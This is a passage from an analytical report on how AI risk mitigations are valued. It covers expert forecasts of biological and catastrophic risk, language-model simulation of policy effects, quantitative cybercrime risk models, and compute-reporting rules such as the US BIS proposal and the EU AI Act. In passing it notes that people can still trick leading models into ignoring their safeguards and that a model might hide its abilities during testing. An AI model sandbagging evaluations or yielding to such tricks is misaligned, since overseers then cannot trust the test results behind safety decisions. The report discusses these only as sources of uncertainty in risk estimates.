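| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The first two risks each fall by nine or ten points, but this may not mean that measures against them work especially well. Saeri and colleagues give three possible explanations for the larger falls. Experts may consider those risks more tractable, mitigations may already be under way, or the risks may have had further to fall. The study's design cannot distinguish between these explanations. If every expert cut every risk by 45%, a risk that started at 20% would fall by 9 points and one that started at 10% would fall by 4.5 points, even though the experts considered both equally treatable.

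Three of the four risks in the table fall by a similar proportion, which would fit such a rule of thumb. Competitive races are the exception. Experts may think governments could restrain a race more easily than they could control dangerous capabilities, but the starting estimate is too uncertain (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) to support much of a conclusion.

The larger obstacle to ranking measures is that the experts may not all have assessed the same ones. Saeri and colleagues described pragmatic mitigations briefly because they worried that details, such as a share of national income, would anchor people's answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured mandatory audits and another a treaty. The study therefore gives a rough idea of how much experts expect a reasonable effort to reduce each risk, and how much risk would remain.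 The experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations.

These probabilities are also hard to compare with the biological forecasts. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year if the chance is the same each year, which is more than three times the highest figure in the table of biological forecasts. The Delphi category includes cyberattacks and financial losses, so its probability should be higher, although its threshold for deaths is ten times as high. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the biological forecasts are medians.

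### How accurate are the forecasters?

One of the biological forecasts soon proved wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Models could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats by then, which was a second ability on the list.

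This error also affects the risk estimates. The median expert had put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and at 0.3% without that condition. Once AI had matched them, consistent experts should have moved a long way towards 1.5%. But a later survey, which began after August 2025, again produced a median of 0.3% for a very similar event. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the survey, which covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

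The two panels were different, and some members of the second may not have known how well models did on the virology test. Even so, the comparison suggests that people may not revise their forecasts the way the first panel said it would. The 0.4% forecast for the package of safeguards has the same weakness, because it is also about a hypothetical situation.

Parry and colleagues mainly wanted the 77 forecasters to predict the result of a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, some with only the internet and some with LLMs as well. The forecasters estimated how many people in each group would complete all three core tasks.

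| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected LLMs to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues consider this order robust because it held in more than 75% of the resampled versions of their data. They are less sure of the size of the gaps because the groups were small, and they draw no definite conclusion from a single trial. Virologists may have been the least accurate because they forget how hard their work is for a beginner. If other trials produce the same order, choosing a panel only for its subject knowledge would be a mistake.

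Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices with laboratory work. An analyst therefore can't correct expert forecasts by shifting them all in the same direction. The trial also used models from summer 2025, so the forecasts that were too high for those models may not be too high for later ones.

After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%. If their outbreak estimates are also right, there is less risk for each safeguard to reduce, so each contributes less in absolute terms.

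The forecasters also disagreed widely at the start, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Even if they all agreed that a safeguard would halve the risk, someone at the lower figure would expect it to prevent one outbreak every 40,000 years, and someone at the higher figure would expect it to prevent one every 200 years. The range narrowed a good deal in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial result, so some of the new agreement may be imitation.

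Parry and colleagues also asked what would follow if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and only 5% without. The median forecast for the annual risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled the forecast risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill. These figures give a rough ceiling for the value of safeguards on models. In that scenario, a safeguard that stopped all the extra help would reduce the annual risk by about 0.4 percentage points.

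Both checks tested forecasts of what AI can do, but ranking safeguards requires forecasts of how well they work. Forecasts for the package of safeguards will also be hard to score. Whether an event has a yearly chance of 0.4% or 1.25%, it probably won't happen in 2028, so its absence would be almost no evidence about which forecast was better. Forecasters could instead predict something observable and more frequent, such as the share of suspicious DNA orders that screening companies catch in a planned test.

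### Simulated judgements

Expert panels are slow, and no panel could assess every combination of a long list of policies. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, tried using language models for part of the work. They studied policies that members of the public had proposed for three possible harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. The 31 policies for political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways.

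The method has four steps:

1. A language model writes short stories about a harm in the United States about five years ahead.
2. A language model rewrites each story as if a chosen set of policies were in force.
3. A language model scores the severity of the harm, and how many people it affects, in both versions. The fall in the scores is the estimated benefit.
4. A search program keeps the sets of policies that do best, mixes and alters them, and repeats the process until it stops finding improvements.

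The benefit is only part of what the search program tries to maximise. The full score is

score = α × fall in perceived harm − β × cost + γ × public support

The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. The research team rated the cost of each policy, and members of the public rated how much they wanted it. The program puts all the components on a common scale before combining them.

The choice of weights greatly changes the recommendation. With equal weights, the best set contained one or two policies and lowered severity by 1.28 points on a five-point scale. When only harm counted, the best set contained 11 policies on average and lowered severity by 1.76 points, but it often included some that the team considered unworkable or illegal. Part of the difference arises because the formula adds up the costs of all the policies in a set but averages their public support, so each extra policy has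 to clearly reduce harm to be included.

There is some reason to doubt the small gap between 1.28 and 1.76 points. With equal weights, the only policy recommended against political manipulation was that technology companies should be transparent about how they collect and use data. It is hard to believe that this alone would deliver most of the benefit of a much larger programme. A language model asked to rewrite a story with a policy in force may write a happier story whatever the policy is.

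Barnett and colleagues checked the model's scores against ratings by 109 members of the public, who read 18 scenarios covering the three harms. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 is a perfect match. These correlations are fairly high, but the human ratings are an unreliable standard. In an earlier and broader set of 234 scenarios, agreement between raters was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Barnett and colleagues also compared the model with two others, which gave lower scores overall but showed similar reductions in harm.

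These checks show that the model can roughly reproduce how serious a story seems to ordinary readers. They don't show that the policies would have the effects the stories describe. Barnett and colleagues state that their data concern perceived rather than actual harm, and they recommend the method as a starting point for discussion, to help policymakers decide which options deserve a proper evaluation. The method could be useful for that because it can search through combinations that no panel would have time to read. Researchers could test it as a predictor by running it on policies that some countries have adopted and others have not, then comparing its scores with how the actual harm changed.

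## How can a risk model estimate a measure's contribution?

A forecaster who estimates the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic has to judge a long chain of events at once. A risk model splits the chain into steps that experts can judge separately, then calculates the overall risk. An analyst can then change the step that a measure affects and see how much the overall risk changes, as nuclear analysts do with a plant's safeguards.

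### Building the model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, sets out six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, defined by the type of attacker, the target and the kind of attack.
2. Break the scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate each quantity for a world without AI.
4. For each quantity, find a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for scoring AI models) that tests a relevant ability.
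5. Ask experts how the quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a figure for the whole scenario.

For a crime, the figure is the product of four quantities:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The fifth step links test scores to harm. Experts take a benchmark task and suppose it is the hardest one a model can solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain piece of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model comes out, an analyst can use its score to find the matching estimates without consulting the experts again. This saves time, since one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

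The sixth step uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of events joined by arrows. An arrow means that one event changes the probability of another. Here, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the steps of the attack, and from each step to the next. If attackers must complete every step, the network multiplies the probabilities. If attackers can try two independent routes and need only one to work, their chance of success is

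1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

where p and q are the chances for each route.

Experts give ranges as well as best guesses, so the method also needs Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks a random value for each quantity, favouring values the experts think likely, and calculates the total harm. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

### Where a measure enters the model

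In a hypothetical example, criminal groups make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year, trying to lock victims' files and demand payment. Each successful attempt does $200,000 of damage.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get into the network with a fraudulent email | 20% |
| Spread to the important computers | 50% |
| Lock the files | 50% |

An attempt succeeds 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), so there are 50 successes a year and the expected harm is $10 million. Better email filters halve the chance of the first step, from 20% to 10%. That leaves 25 successes and $5 million of expected harm, so the filters contribute a $5 million reduction. Halving the chance of either other step, the number of attempts or the damage per success would contribute the same amount. A measure's contribution depends on the proportion by which it lowers one of these quantities. Taking ten percentage points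 off the first step halves the harm, but taking ten points off the second, from 50% to 40%, reduces it by a fifth.

The result changes if attackers have another way in. Suppose they can also exploit out-of-date software, which works 15% of the time.

| Ways into the network | Harm without filters | Harm with filters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email only | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
| Email or software, but only one per attempt | $10 million | $7.5 million | 25% |
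| Email and software in the same attempt | $16 million | $11.75 million | 27% |

In the second row, the groups switch to software once email becomes the worse route, which halves the filters' value. An analyst who left the software route out of the model would credit the filters with a 50% reduction in every case.

The filters may also change the number of attempts. If a fifth of the groups give up because their odds of success are lower, harm falls to $4 million. If the groups double their attempts instead, harm returns to $10 million and the filters contribute nothing. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its models leave out this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

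A risk model can support a clear ranking of measures even when its estimate of total harm is very uncertain. Suppose one random draw puts the three steps at 12%, 60% and 40%, for an expected harm of about $5.8 million, and another puts them at 28%, 45% and 70%, for about $17.6 million. Halving the first step removes half of the expected harm in both draws, so it beats a measure that cuts attempts by 30% in both. But the model only converts an effect on one step into an effect on harm, so the analyst needs separate evidence that the filters halve the first step.

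### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. These range from email fraud by amateurs to spying by state-backed groups, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of infrastructure. The paper divides the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods.

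For the baseline without AI, the SaferAI researchers used figures from government agencies, police forces, security companies, consultancies and the specialist press. Most of the figures covered the previous two or three years, before criminals widely used AI. An expert then reviewed each baseline. To test this kind of review, they gave one expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a review can catch obvious errors, but it doesn't show that the other figures were right. Good data on failed attacks barely exist, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

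The risk models use two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and with an AI that could reliably solve every task.

The team approached 43 human experts, and nine of them estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team used estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented cybersecurity experts. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, so its estimates can be compared with those of the human experts.

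| Estimate | Language model compared with the human experts |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of success | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Numbers of attackers and attempts, and damage | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Rise in total harm | Much smaller, with a gap that can exceed a factor of ten |

The last row follows from the one above it because the errors multiply. An estimator that is 70% too low on each of attackers, attempts and damage gets only 2.7% of the correct total (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Murray and colleagues accept that the language model's totals may be systematically too low. The human estimates are also an imperfect standard. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently made without taking the baseline into account.

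The models estimated that the AI of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for fraudulent emails. Expected harm was much higher still with an AI that could solve every benchmark task. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm fell with the AI of October 2025. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Part of the fall also came from its ranges, which were narrower and less skewed than the baseline ranges and so had lower averages. Taken literally, the espionage result implies that a safeguard that blocked spies from using AI would increase the harm they do, which is hard to believe.

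The largest contributor among the four quantities varied by scenario, but it was never attempts per attacker. Murray and colleagues divided the increase in harm among the quantities using Shapley values, applied to logarithms because the quantities are multiplied together. For example, suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.2, attempts per attacker by 1.1 and the chance of success by 1.5, and leaves damage unchanged. Harm then nearly doubles (1.2 × 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.98), with 27% of the increase attributed to the number of attackers, 14% to attempts and 59% to the chance of success. These shares show where AI adds harm, but a measure may remove more harm by acting on a different quantity. Even if AI mainly helps criminals break in, the best use of a small budget might be backup copies, which reduce the damage from attacks with or without AI.

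The estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, a minority of very bad outcomes raised the average of the human experts' results above the range that contained the middle half of them. Uncertainty grew with the AI's ability in almost every scenario. All four quantities contributed to it about equally, so better data on any one of them would reduce it only a little. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

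The nine models estimate only the risk that AI adds, not what a safeguard contributes. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not respond. The team justified these assumptions by arguing that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that people could still trick even leading AI models into ignoring their safeguards. The team suggests that later versions could include a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, because attackers can still work without AI. For example, if AI raises annual harm from $10 million to $16 million and safeguards keep half of the attackers from using it, harm would be about $13 million, and the safeguards would contribute a $3 million reduction.

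*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes another proposal, which adds defensive controls to the Bayesian network as events. This would represent a safeguard more directly, but it needs many more estimates. An event that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on six needs 64.

### A single factor from incident counts

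A much simpler approach is to count incidents before and after a measure. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes this for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions:

control effectiveness = 1 − (incidents after ÷ incidents before)

remaining risk = (1 − control effectiveness) × original risk

In Dixon's example, a company requires human approval for its AI agents' actions, and unauthorised actions fall from 100 a year to 20. Control effectiveness is 0.8, so 20% of the risk remains. Dixon presents this as a preliminary attempt, and the formula does not adjust for other reasons incidents might have fallen.

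Several things could have changed at the same time. In each row below, the company's records show the same fall from 100 to 20.

| What else changed | Incidents expected without approval | Actual incidents with approval | Control effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Staff used the agents half as much | 50 | 20 | 0.60 |
| The first year was unusually bad, and 60 is normal | 60 | 20 | 0.67 |
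| Staff began to report only half of all incidents | 100 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Staff used the agents twice as much | 200 | 20 | 0.90 |

The situation in the third row is probably common, since companies tend to add controls after a bad year. A better model, a second control introduced in the same month, or attackers moving to easier targets could also reduce the count. A similar department without the approval process would provide a better baseline than the previous year's count. If that department also started at 100 and fell to 50, the right comparison is 20 with 50, which gives 0.6.

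Incident counts also ignore severity. If the 80 incidents that the company prevented would have caused only 10% of the harm, the process has removed 10% of the risk. Small counts are unreliable as well. A company that goes from two serious breaches one year to none the next scores a perfect 1.0, but if breaches happen at random at an average of two a year, about 14% of years will have none without any change in the risk.

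The method fails for catastrophes that have never happened, because it would require dividing zero by zero. To combine several kinds of risk, Dixon suggests weighting each by its past losses, which would give these catastrophes a weight of zero.

For frequent incidents, however, a before-and-after count with a good comparison group provides evidence about a real measure, which the cybercrime models lack. An analyst could use the corrected figure of 0.6 to lower the probability of one step in a risk model, then use the model to calculate the effect on total harm.

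### Disputes over the numbers

Jackson and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop with 22 experts. Several of the authors helped develop the methods it discusses, so many of its criticisms come from people who want the approach to succeed.

One criticism is that the models omit most of what could go wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists example attackers, targets and attack types that can be combined in 560 ways, while the cybercrime study covers only nine scenarios. The totals may therefore be only lower bounds on the risk. Jackson and colleagues reply that a lower bound can be good enough for deciding which measures to prioritize, but not for showing that a system is safe.

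That reply works only if the measures perform similarly in the scenarios that the model leaves out. Suppose the modelled scenarios contain $10 million of harm. Measure A removes half of that harm but none elsewhere, while measure B removes 20% of all harm. Within the model, A ranks higher because it removes $5 million of harm and B removes $2 million. If the missing scenarios contain another $30 million, B removes $8 million in total, compared with A's $5 million, and is the better choice. The more specialised a measure is, the more its rank depends on which scenarios the analyst chose.

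*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper version of this problem. Nobody can estimate the probability of a harm that nobody has imagined, and people tend to expect future disasters to resemble past ones. The paper proposes that one group regularly write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American terrorism insurance already works partly like this. A US government programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

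Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that, under reasonable assumptions about costs, their process gives better estimates than past events alone. They also expect it to restrain exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give little weight to a story with implausible details. The process would probably lengthen the list of scenarios, and detailed stories could show where a measure might interrupt a catastrophe. It is less clear that the probabilities would be accurate. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers are told exactly what happened and estimate what it would cost them, which is much easier than estimating how likely it is.

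The link from benchmarks to harm is also weak. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmarks are most useful for showing that an ability exists, but they don't measure how likely people are to use it or how much damage would follow. In the cybercrime study, for example, the largest estimated increase was for fraudulent emails, but neither of the study's benchmarks tests whether an AI can deceive people. A model might also hide its abilities during a test, or the testers might fail to bring them out. Either would lower every estimate that depends on the test.

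Researchers can check parts of a risk model even when they can't check the total. For example, they can run a trial in which novices attempt one step of an attack with and without AI, then compare the result with the risk model's estimate. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory shows why such checks are useful, because AI helped far less than most forecasters had expected. But trials can test only AI models that already exist, and no one can run a realistic trial of state-backed spies attacking their targets.

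Some workshop participants worried that detailed models give a false sense of accuracy. Each extra quantity needs its own estimate and may be related to all the others. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities form 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting. Participants generally preferred to update a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI, rather than only on a fixed schedule.

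Defenders of numerical estimates answer that precise claims are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays flat, the modelers have to explain why, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise can be defended after almost any result. This is a good argument for publishing the numbers, but testing them is harder in practice because AI abilities and patterns of crime are changing at the same time, which makes it hard to trace a change in losses to a particular level of AI ability.

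Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but rank measures A, B and C in the same order. That shared order is useful for ranking the measures, provided that the models don't contain the same mistake, as they might if they relied on the same benchmarks or the same language model. It doesn't settle whether a measure is worth its cost, because that also depends on the annual damage, which the two models estimate differently.

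## How much does compute reporting contribute?

Several steps separate a report about a training run from any harm it prevents. As with the steps of a cyberattack, an analyst can give each one a probability. Five things have to happen:

1. The developer of a dangerous model crosses the compute threshold.
2. The developer reports the training run truthfully.
3. An official reads the report and recognises the danger.
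4. The government has the legal power to do something about it.
5. The government acts in time, and the action works.

Suppose the probabilities are 80%, 90%, 50%, 60% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Then

share of dangerous models stopped = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 11%

| Change | Share stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Every dangerous model crosses the threshold and every report is truthful | 15% |
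| The government always has the power to act | 18% |
| The government has no power to act | 0% |

A lower threshold or heavier fines for false reports would improve only the first two steps, which were already the most likely to succeed. Even a complete register would stop nothing by this route if the government has no power to act.

A reporting duty could also work even if the government never acts on the reports. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that companies behave more carefully when they have to document risks and outsiders can examine the documents. A developer that must describe its security may improve it first, for fear of a future lawsuit. This effect should be weaker when the government keeps the reports secret.

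Compute reporting contributes more when another law, such as a testing or audit mandate, means officials can act on the reports. Officials can enforce such a mandate only against developers they know about. Suppose testing halves the risk from every developer it reaches, and officials already know the developers behind 90% of the risk. A reporting duty that reveals the remaining developers would then remove another 5% of the original risk (half of 10%). If officials knew the developers behind only 60% of the risk, it would remove another 20%.

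The first case is probably more accurate today, since most large developers are already well known. Advance notice may therefore be more useful than a list of developers. Testers need time to prepare, and outsiders may never hear of a model that a company uses only internally.

### The American proposal of 2024

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the US Commerce Department to collect reports from the developers of powerful AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule in September 2024, which appeared in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2024). Either of two activities would trigger a report:

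- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring or building a computing cluster (a group of networked machines) with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second

A cluster at its own threshold would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations if it ran at its theoretical maximum. Real clusters are slower, and one running at 40% of its maximum would take 29 days. The cluster duty would therefore show officials who could train a very large model within weeks, even if the owner had announced no plans to do so.

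Companies would email BIS every quarter and list any such activities planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer questions from BIS about their training plans, their physical and digital security, who owned and held the model's weights, and the results of red teaming. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. BIS planned a separate survey, with a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

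BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. BIS had already sent a mandatory survey to the likely developers in January 2024, so it would have had some of the information without the rule. The rule would have added regular updates and reports from newcomers.

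BIS justified the rule mostly on defence grounds. It argued that the government needed to know whether American companies were producing enough advanced models for the defence industry, and whether those models were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. BIS did not estimate the value of any of this. Thea Kendler, a senior Commerce official quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, described the aim as "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". That is an intermediate objective, and the rule might have achieved most of it.

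Compute reporting's contribution to preventing catastrophes is much harder to defend. The proposed regulation would have required companies to notify BIS, answer its questions and correct mistakes, but would not have let BIS stop a training run or a release. BIS expected the information to help the government decide whether to act, but any action would have needed another law or public money. BIS also had to keep the answers confidential unless the President decided that secrecy harmed national defence, so neither the public nor rival companies could have put much pressure on a careless developer.

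Quarterly reports could also have come too late. Notifications were due in the middle of January, April, July and October. A company that decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 May could have waited until 15 July to notify BIS, and its answers to BIS's questions would have been due in mid-August at the earliest. A run near the threshold could have finished by then. Most companies probably plan such large runs more than three months ahead, so BIS would usually have had some warning.

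In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, accepted that the data would help the government understand the industry, but objected to the thresholds because it considered compute a poor measure of risk. A large model may be harmless, while a smaller model that performs better may be dangerous. The think tank wanted thresholds based on performance, in line with draft guidelines from another part of the Commerce Department. Performance thresholds would identify dangerous models more accurately, but they could not replace a notice given before training, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

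Its other objection was that informal, cross-border open-source projects may have no clear owner to file a report. Few such projects could pay for 10²⁶ operations, so the duty to notify would rarely have applied to them. The questions about weights are a better example of the problem, because a company that publishes a model's weights cannot say who has them or how well they are protected.

The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. A month later, Casper and colleagues warned that the revocation might permanently stall the rule. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed the order's reporting requirement as revoked.

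### Reporting duties in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. California and New York have adopted their own rules.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What accompanies the report | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and owners of large clusters | Further questions from BIS | Executive order revoked |
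| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Duties to assess risks, secure the model and report incidents | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Public bodies can check developers' claims | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours | Registration due by 1 January 2027 |

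China and South Korea also had registration requirements by February 2025, according to a comparison of seven jurisdictions by Casper and colleagues.

A report under the EU's law should contribute more than one under the American proposal, because crossing the EU's threshold brings duties that can make the model safer. The report itself adds only the difference between what those duties achieve with it and what they would achieve if the authorities had to find the models themselves.

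### How many models does a threshold catch?

A threshold that is easy to administer one year may cover far too many models a few years later. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. Their method has four steps:

1. Project the total computation available for AI. One source suggested growth of 3.4 times a year and another 6.3 times. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight, which produces a central estimate of 4.1.
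2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Divide this amount among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, each group of models ten times as large as the next received roughly ten times as much computation in total.
4. Draw models at random from each group until its computation runs out, then count those above each threshold.

The table's figures come from 1,000 runs of the model, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. One of these, the share of the year's training computation that goes to the largest AI model, varied from roughly 5% to 50%. A low share leaves room for many companies to train AI models of nearly the same size. The table gives the median number of AI models released by the end of each year and the range that contained 90% of the results.

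| End of year | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025, outside estimates put the actual numbers at about 30 and 2. A straight line between their medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives almost exactly those figures for April. This is a weak test, because they already had the counts when they made the forecast. The end of 2026 will be a much harder test, because their median forecast is for the number of models above 10²⁶ operations to rise from 2 to 24 in those 20 months.

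Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within its 90% ranges. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because they had fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023, which include the years being predicted, and because some of the ranges are very wide. For models above 10²³ operations in 2023, the range was 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

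The medians may be too low, because the database behind them lists only notable models. Any missing models are probably much smaller than the largest ones, so their omission matters more for low thresholds. But a count of all models overstates how many a particular law covers. The EU's rules don't apply to a model available only in China, and may not apply to one that only makes images. The number of reporting companies will also grow more slowly than the number of models if the same few developers release most of them.

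The growth matters because officials have to read the reports. The medians imply 22 new models above the EU's threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028. An office that can examine 25 models a year could cover all the new ones in 2025 but only about half in 2028. In the five-step chain, wide coverage at the first step would lower the chance that an official recognises a danger at the third. The EU and the US drafters both anticipated this problem and let officials change the threshold.

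A threshold could instead move automatically with the size of the largest model. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a threshold covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. The workload would be predictable, but the models that no longer need reports might be just as risky as before. If the largest model grows from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, the threshold rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, and a new model of 5 × 10²⁵ operations no longer needs a report, even though it is just as capable of helping a criminal as it would have been a year earlier. A moving threshold therefore suits a government that is mainly worried about unprecedented abilities, but not one worried about abilities becoming widespread.

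### Dangerous models below the threshold

A compute threshold can cover many harmless models and still miss dangerous ones. Suppose 165 models exceed it, of which five are dangerous, and two more dangerous models fall below it. Then 97% of the reports concern harmless models, and the reporting duty covers only 71% of the dangerous ones.

Models can fall on the wrong side of a reporting threshold because training isn't the only source of an AI system's abilities. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. One comes from inference, the computation a model uses each time it answers. A model that works on a problem for longer, or tries it many times, can sometimes match a better one. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by generating 1.5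 to 2.5 times as much text.

Another gain comes from the tools and software that people build around a model. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. Groups without a large developer's resources have since built similar systems. None of this adds to the computation used to train the underlying model, so a report filed at the time of training does not cover it. Ansari points out that the EU's threshold and the revoked American one also did not cover inference.

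These gains may reduce coverage less than they first appear to because, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, many of the best-known systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. The developer of such a model would already be on a register, even though the builder of the system around it would not. Officials would know whom to ask about the model, but might not learn what someone else had built with it. Goemans and colleagues argue that the number of people who can do something dangerous still grows as cheaper models improve, even if the most capable systems continue to need the best models. A reporting duty's coverage is therefore probably highest for dangers that appear first in the largest models and declines as each ability spreads.

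More generally, technical change may weaken compute thresholds over time, as Peter Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window*.

### Does registration have a downside?

Casper and colleagues defend registration as part of a wider argument about how much evidence regulators should need before they act. They distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers work, such as a duty to keep records. Uncertainty about risks can be a reason to delay the first kind, but they consider it a reason to adopt the second, which produces information. A badly placed compute threshold would make some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a risk they call "practically negligible" beside the large-scale dangers of AI. They also argue that compute may be the only workable filter until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

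The American estimate of the burden supports them on cost. At $200 for an hour of a company's time, 5,000 hours a year would cost $1 million. If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, the duty would pay for itself by lowering the yearly probability of one by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. A duty with a complete chain behind it would plausibly achieve that. But if no official can act on the reports, even $1 million a year may be too much.

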